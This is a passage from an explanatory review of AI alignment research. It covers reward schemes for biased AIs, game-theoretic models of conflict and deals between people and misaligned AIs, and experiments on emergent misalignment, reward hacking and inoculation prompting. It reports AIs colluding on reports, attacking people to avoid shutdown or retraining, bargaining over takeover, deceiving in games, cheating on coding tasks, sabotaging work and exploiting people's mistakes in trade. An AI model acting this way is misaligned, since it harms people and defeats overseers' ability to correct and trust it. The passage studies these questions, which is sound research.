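Suppose one AI has a bias of 0.2 and the other −0.2, and designers know that the biases are opposite but not how large they are. Each AI takes its own action, and people want both actions to match θ. Rewarded separately, the AIs choose θ + 0.2 and θ − 0.2. Now penalise both by k times the squared difference between their actions. Each action's error shrinks from b to

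$$\frac{b}{1+2k}.$$

With k = 4.5, the AIs choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02. By increasing the penalty, designers can bring these choices as close to θ as they like and still infer the size of the biases from the small remaining gap.

This is a special case of a theorem that allows biases of different sizes. Bergemann and colleagues describe the method as competition, but here both AIs receive the same penalty, so the added reward gives them a common interest. The method also relies on their biases being opposed, much as the two drug companies' biases cancelled in Collina and colleagues' example. If both AIs had a bias of 0.2, they would agree on θ + 0.2 and receive no penalty, and nobody would notice a problem. Copies of one model may well have the same bias.

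The theorem requires designers to know how one AI's bias determines the other's. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases can vary independently.

Another of their methods uses the AIs' beliefs about each other. For example, two AIs each privately see a signal, H or L. Half the time both see H, and otherwise one sees H and the other L. People want the AIs to act only if both saw H, but each AI always prefers to act. Designers ask each AI what it saw, allow only the action people want given the two reports, and cancel the benefit an AI gets from acting. They then score each report by how well it predicts the other one. An AI that saw H expects a score of 5/9 for reporting it and 1/3 for lying. One that saw L expects 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for lying. Honesty scores 2/9 higher in both cases, and designers can multiply the scores until this difference outweighs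 any other reason to lie.

But this calculation assumes that the other AI is honest. If both always reported H, each would average 7/9, compared with 2/3 when both are honest. The scheme still discourages this collusion, because either AI could gain by breaking the agreement. Designers also need to know what each type of AI believes about the others.

A more basic limitation of coupled rewards is that they work only if the AIs care about them. An AI whose aims no longer depend on its reward would ignore the penalty for disagreement, but it would still face a limit on its actions. Bergemann and colleagues call their applications deliberately stylised. They also note that real AI agents act over long sequences and that designers may change the rules in response to the agents' actions.

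### Conflicts that both sides can lose

An AI whose aims are very different from people's may still share some interests with them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a misaligned AI that is roughly as capable as people, so either side could lose a fight. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it, which its owner may legally do at any time.

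If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one does, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack, although both would be better off if neither did. Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, since it already expects the worst.

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or given new goals, which would in effect transfer some of the payoff from people to the AI. If people exploit an AI that obeys, the two sides have 5,000 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. A split of 1,500 and 3,500 satisfies both, but no split would work if there were only 3,999 to divide. Salib and Goldstein call these rights "roughly zero sum" because whatever they give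 the AI they take from people. People would therefore be tempted to withdraw them, and the AI would know this.

They argue instead for giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell its work, such as a vaccine design, for computing power to use as it wished. Each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, compared with 1 if they don't trade. An attack gains the attacker at most 5,000 and ends all trade, so trading yields more after 1,667 exchanges.

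This calculation gives a distant trade the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only increase the number of trades needed, but this holds only if the discount is tiny. If each trade counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300. The total reaches 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The argument therefore works only if trades are frequent or valuable and there is little risk that the relationship will end.

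Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes this as an assurance game, in which each side wants peace only if it expects peace from the other. If the trades are worth 6,000 in total, trading is better than attacking only when the other side's chance of attacking is below 50%. If they are worth 5,100, that chance must be below about 9%.

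Overseers' precautions can push this game toward conflict or toward peace. Preparing to destroy an AI at the first opportunity gives it a reason to strike first. Measures that only make an attack less likely to succeed reduce what the AI could gain by fighting, without reducing the benefits of peace. Planning for an opponent is therefore compatible with the non-adversarial principle, which accepts safeguards as a second line of defence.

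### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

Under other proposals, people would pay the AI directly instead of changing the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that conspire against people but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. People could pay such an AI to reveal its misalignment and help guard against more dangerous successors. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the reasoning behind such deals: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

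The share of resources needed to persuade an AI not to attempt a takeover might depend on its chance of success and how much it trusts the offer. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking control of all resources and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept a reliable promise of just over 10% of them. If it thinks people will keep the promise only half the time, they would have to promise just over 20%. Safety measures that reduced its chance of success to 2% would lower these shares to just over 2% and 4%.

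An AI would accept a smaller share of resources if each extra unit matters less to it than the one before. If it values a share by its square root, 1% of resources is worth a tenth as much to it as 100%, so it should settle for just over 1%. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that the case for making offers to such AIs is extremely strong, since satisfying them would take very little of the future's resources.

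Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would have preferences like these, or whether its preferences would be stable enough to bargain over. Transformer reports that experts also disagree about what a deal with an AI would consist of.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Salib and Goldstein concede that no court could enforce a contract between people and AIs not to fight, since the winner of the fight would control any courts that survived. They rely instead on small trades, because a court can enforce each of those separately.

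A large payment in the future is harder to guarantee. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025), an AI agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People compensate it later if they can verify that it complied, so the AI has to do its part first. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs are also badly placed to judge promises, because people have so much control over what AIs see. A real offer may look the same to an AI as a test.

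*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* agrees that credibility is a central obstacle but considers it more manageable than earlier work suggested. It favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, without relying on long-term promises. These deals work better for small favours than for the large payments a stronger AI might demand.

### When one side is much stronger

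Bargaining power depends on what each side could get by fighting. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40% from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI would instead win 99% of the time and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, the AI would expect about 98% from war. Both sides would still gain from peace, so the game would still be general-sum, but people could keep no more than about 2% in a peaceful settlement.

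The same problem affects deals. An AI with a 90% chance of taking over would want 90% of all resources, even from people it trusted completely. If it thought they had only a 50% chance of keeping their word, no offer would be large enough. *Linkpost making deals with early schemers*, by a co-author of the Redwood proposal, accepts that AIs powerful enough to take over would probably refuse a deal.

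Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could remain worthwhile long after AIs surpass people at every task. An AI's time may be so valuable that it gains by paying people to do simpler work, even if it could do the work better. They accept that an AI would have no reason to trade if it could win a war without losing anything and had no shortage of time or computing power. Trade could also fail sooner if the AI's scarcest resource were something people need to survive, such as energy, because supporting a person might then take more energy than their work was worth.

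Rights could also help an AI reach that position, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein suggest recognising an AI's contracts and property only as long as it doesn't use them to increase its ability to harm people. They also argue that an AI of moderate power would attack anyway if it had no rights. That conclusion follows from the payoffs they chose, and people who doubt that conflict is the default have more reason to worry about the danger that rights would add.

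### Trades that people regret

Trade makes both sides better off only if they know what is good for them. Suppose someone pays 3 for something she believes is worth 6 to her but is really worth 1. She agreed freely, but she has lost 2 while expecting to gain 3. People make such mistakes systematically, and an AI that understood them well could, without breaking a contract or attacking anyone, make a series of offers that people would accept and be worse off for accepting.

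Courts and consumer laws protect buyers from some of these mistakes, but they rely on someone recognising that a trade was bad, which gets harder as the seller's understanding outgrows the regulator's. An AI could screen offers on people's behalf, but it would need to know what is good for them even when they don't. Building such an AI would mean solving a large part of the alignment problem, which trade was supposed to let us avoid.

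## Does training a model as an opponent change how it behaves elsewhere?

Many of the methods described so far train a model to attack a defender, argue against a solver or outsell a rival. The model may keep some of what it learned after this training ends. It could pick up an opponent's habits from rewards for beating someone, from training texts that portray AI as humanity's enemy, or from what developers tell it about its own training.

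### Learning to win games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play, with one model playing both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple negotiation game. The winner received 1 and the loser −1, and both received 0 for a draw, so even the negotiation was zero-sum.

The training improved skills that have little to do with games. On eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from an average of 34.0% to 44.5%. A version trained to imitate 25,000 expert games reached 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B, which had already been instruction-tuned, gained 2 points. Some habits carried over to mathematics better than others. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, but it calculated expected values in 78% of games and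 only 28% of solutions.

A model can therefore apply what it learns in a contest to other tasks. Liu and colleagues did not test whether it also becomes less honest or less cooperative, and there seems to be no direct test elsewhere. Their closest result comes from Truth and Deception, a game that was not part of the training. The trained model won 84.0% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 49.6% before training. This is evidence of skill at the game, but only weak evidence about whether the model would deceive someone who asked it for help.

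Playing both sides caused another problem. The same weights receive opposite rewards from every game, and one side may start with an advantage. The researchers therefore subtracted the average payoff for that role in that game from each payoff. For example, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a first player who wins 70% of games and loses the rest averages 0.4, so a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

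Paulus and colleagues expect a similar problem in red-teaming, where an attacker that shares weights with a defender might learn to refuse to write attacks. But in Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues found that a model which practised both roles gave fewer harmful answers. The model was also rewarded for good defence, so we can't tell from this result what practising attacks alone would do. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, a critic's reward overrode its instruction to be honest, and it is unclear how such a critic would behave when used for something else.

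Comparisons of finished models provide indirect evidence. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were similar in strategic depth and coordination, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Across four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Strategic skill evidently doesn't determine how cooperative a model is. But developers change many things between generations, so we can't tell from this comparison whether competitive rewards contributed to these shifts.

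*Four Bridges* (2026) tested leading models in a game designed to elicit deception. Every model deceived the other players at least some of the time, at an average rate of 73%. Two methods developed elsewhere to make models more honest, one of them a form of adversarial training, also reduced deception in this game, so honesty learned outside a game can carry over into it. Testing whether deception learned in a game carries over to ordinary work would require training models in the game and then measuring how often they deceive in ordinary work.

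### Stories about hostile and friendly AI

Language models are trained on many texts about dangerous AI, from science fiction to safety research. Some researchers worry that this will make the models behave like the AIs in those texts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

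The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would help an AI with almost any bad goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

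| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The bad examples raised the rate by 6 points in the scenarios they covered and didn't raise it in the others. Choosing at random would give 50%, so even the 51% isn't evidence of a firmly hostile tendency.

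All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of the covered scenarios, and the model given good examples did so in 9%. The model given bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

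Pretraining involves no rewards and the later training was identical, so the experiment separates the effect of the texts from the effect of rewards. It doesn't show which feature of the texts mattered. The good examples often described an AI that considered a harmful action and explained why it chose another, so they may have worked by supplying reasons as much as by portraying AI as friendly. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, and they tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task. Adding the good examples also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

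In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied more capable models that could use tools. They placed Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where serious misconduct would help the AI reach its goal or avoid being replaced. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

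To change a model's expectations of how AIs behave, researchers trained it on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on the largest set of documents reduced the rate of misconduct in one scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about that kind of misconduct. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on safety tasks.

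The baseline models weren't trained on the documents but received the same kind of general fine-tuning, so this experiment also isolates the documents' effect. Many of the stories portrayed an AI with good "mental health", for example one that stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that portrayal was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

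### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

Developers can also change how a model interprets its own training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. When a narrow fault spreads to broad misbehaviour like this, it is called emergent misalignment.

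Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the cheat was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, leaves the reward unchanged, so any difference it makes comes from what the model is told. One explanation is that rewarding a cheat also rewards disobedience unless the model has been told the cheat is allowed.

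Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the method by fine-tuning models on fixed examples, without any rewards. In one test, all the example answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. The researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. When they removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They also trained GPT-4.1 on three sets of examples that normally cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code. A training prompt that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour, while the model still learned the narrow task.

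They propose that the prompt works by making the examples less surprising. Suppose an answer with the unwanted trait has a score z, which the model converts into a probability p. Training on that answer pushes z up by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial z}=1-p.$$

If p is 0.05 without the prompt, the push is 0.95. If the prompt raises p to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

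The prompt's wording mattered in the way this explanation predicts. A prompt saying that the assistant's code often contained subtle errors prevented the broad misbehaviour, but a placebo with almost the same wording and no mention of errors did not. A prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

Kutasov and colleagues report what looks like the reverse effect. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct more when they put an instruction to be ruthless before the examples. Good behaviour is more surprising after such an instruction, so training should push the model towards it more strongly.

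### Is the behaviour gone or hidden?

The permission explanation has lost some support. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same method in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a project member wrote that the original theory was about keeping the model obedient. The member now thinks the method works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training doesn't strengthen the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small removable addition to the model's weights, which supplies the unwanted trait during training. The model receives no message that the trait is allowed, so permission doesn't seem to be necessary.

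A less reassuring explanation is that the model learns to show the trait only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. This can suppress wanted traits too. Varying the prompt's wording sometimes restored the wanted traits, but often made the method much worse at suppressing the unwanted ones. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of inoculation's benefit comes from this effect, which seems to depend heavily on the setup.

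If the trait is tied to a prompt, a similar prompt might bring it back after deployment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment in this way. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the setting where bad behaviour belonged. On questions similar to the training examples, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.51 with one that mentioned a quarantine, 0.43 with a simulation and 0.38 with a sandbox. Even a prompt that negated the training instruction often brought the behaviour back.

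A prompt may bring back a behaviour learned in training even if it doesn't look much like the training prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal state under different prompts. The behaviour was more likely to return when that state was close to the one produced by the training prompt, and this closeness predicted its return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The finding is a correlation from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests that developers cannot rely on blocking prompts that resemble the training prompt.

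However, conditioning on the prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all the models. Prompts that brought out the bad trait worked better than placebos, and some of the protection remained even when the training prompt was present during testing. If the models had simply learned to misbehave whenever they saw that prompt, none should have remained.

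The method also has practical limits. Wichers and colleagues note that developers must know what the bad behaviour is before they can describe it. In early experiments, the prompt sometimes became less effective as training continued. Wichers and colleagues also found that training on fixed examples required quite specific prompts, whereas *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. That difference matters because developers often can't predict which cheat a model will find.

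### When cheating stays narrow

Other groups have had trouble reproducing the spread that inoculation is meant to prevent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters to repeat MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. The models often learned to cheat, but broad misbehaviour appeared inconsistently. In the runs the researchers listed, its average rate ranged from about 2% to 15%, and much of it came from one or two tests.

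They also found that documents describing the cheats raised misbehaviour in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such increase. In those two models, a later rise in misbehaviour could not be attributed to the rewards alone.

Golechha and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six different instructions, some of which forbade cheating and some of which allowed or requested it. The model learned to cheat in every case. On two tests, it misbehaved most often after training with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce misbehaviour. The experiment held the reward fixed and changed only the instructions, but it ran each instruction only once, so it is weak evidence against the original finding. It also used a KL penalty, which the researchers later thought might limit the spread of misbehaviour.

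Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, discover cheats for themselves. The models cheated in many ways and also cheated on new tasks, especially coding tasks and those with an obvious score. But their rates of broad misbehaviour stayed near zero on the same six tests, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

The researchers next tried to make cheating lead to broader misbehaviour by forbidding it in the strongest terms while continuing to reward it. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and the prohibition never appeared in the models' reasoning. About 50 further steps of training produced no broad misbehaviour. This is some evidence that rewarding disobedience doesn't teach models to misbehave in general, although a longer run that began with the prohibition would be a better test.

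Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned separate tricks instead of a hostile character. Documents about reward hacking might have led earlier models to treat the tricks as signs of a single malicious personality, but no experiment has tested this separately. A commenter on their post adds that several unpublished attempts to make the behavior spread beyond the training task also failed, so such spread may be less common than published results suggest.

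### A friendly framing can stay narrow too

If a model trained as an opponent is often hostile only within that exercise, good behaviour may also be limited to the settings where it was trained. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, training a model on documents about well-behaved AI did not protect it from emergent misalignment when it was later fine-tuned on bad examples.

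Kutasov and colleagues also struggled at first to find training that carried over. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave in situations much like the tests, but the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

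A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, achieved the same result with 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million. It also did better on a broader audit, which matters more because a model can score low for misbehavior on a test that resembles its training data and still have problems elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had trained on situations like the tests and almost never misbehaved on one of the main tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

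The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. These comparisons used fine-tuning on examples without a reward, so the differences come from the content of the examples. They don't show that good explanations would still reduce misconduct if training rewarded cheating, and the researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage it.

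The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats how an AI's motives carry over to new situations as a separate problem from an AI that pretends to be aligned. He calls it the "science of non-adversarial generalization". An AI may have no hostile intent and hide nothing, yet its motives may lead it to act harmfully in a situation unlike any in its training. Removing all conflict from its training would not rule this out.

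Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic, because current models carry good behaviour over to new situations fairly well. He compares them to image classifiers, which can be fooled in ways that people can't but are often reliable enough to use. He also thinks flaws in an AI's motives matter less if its main job is to follow instructions safely than if it pursues its own long-term plans. But the less an AI's motives resemble a person's, the harder it is to predict how it will behave in a new situation.
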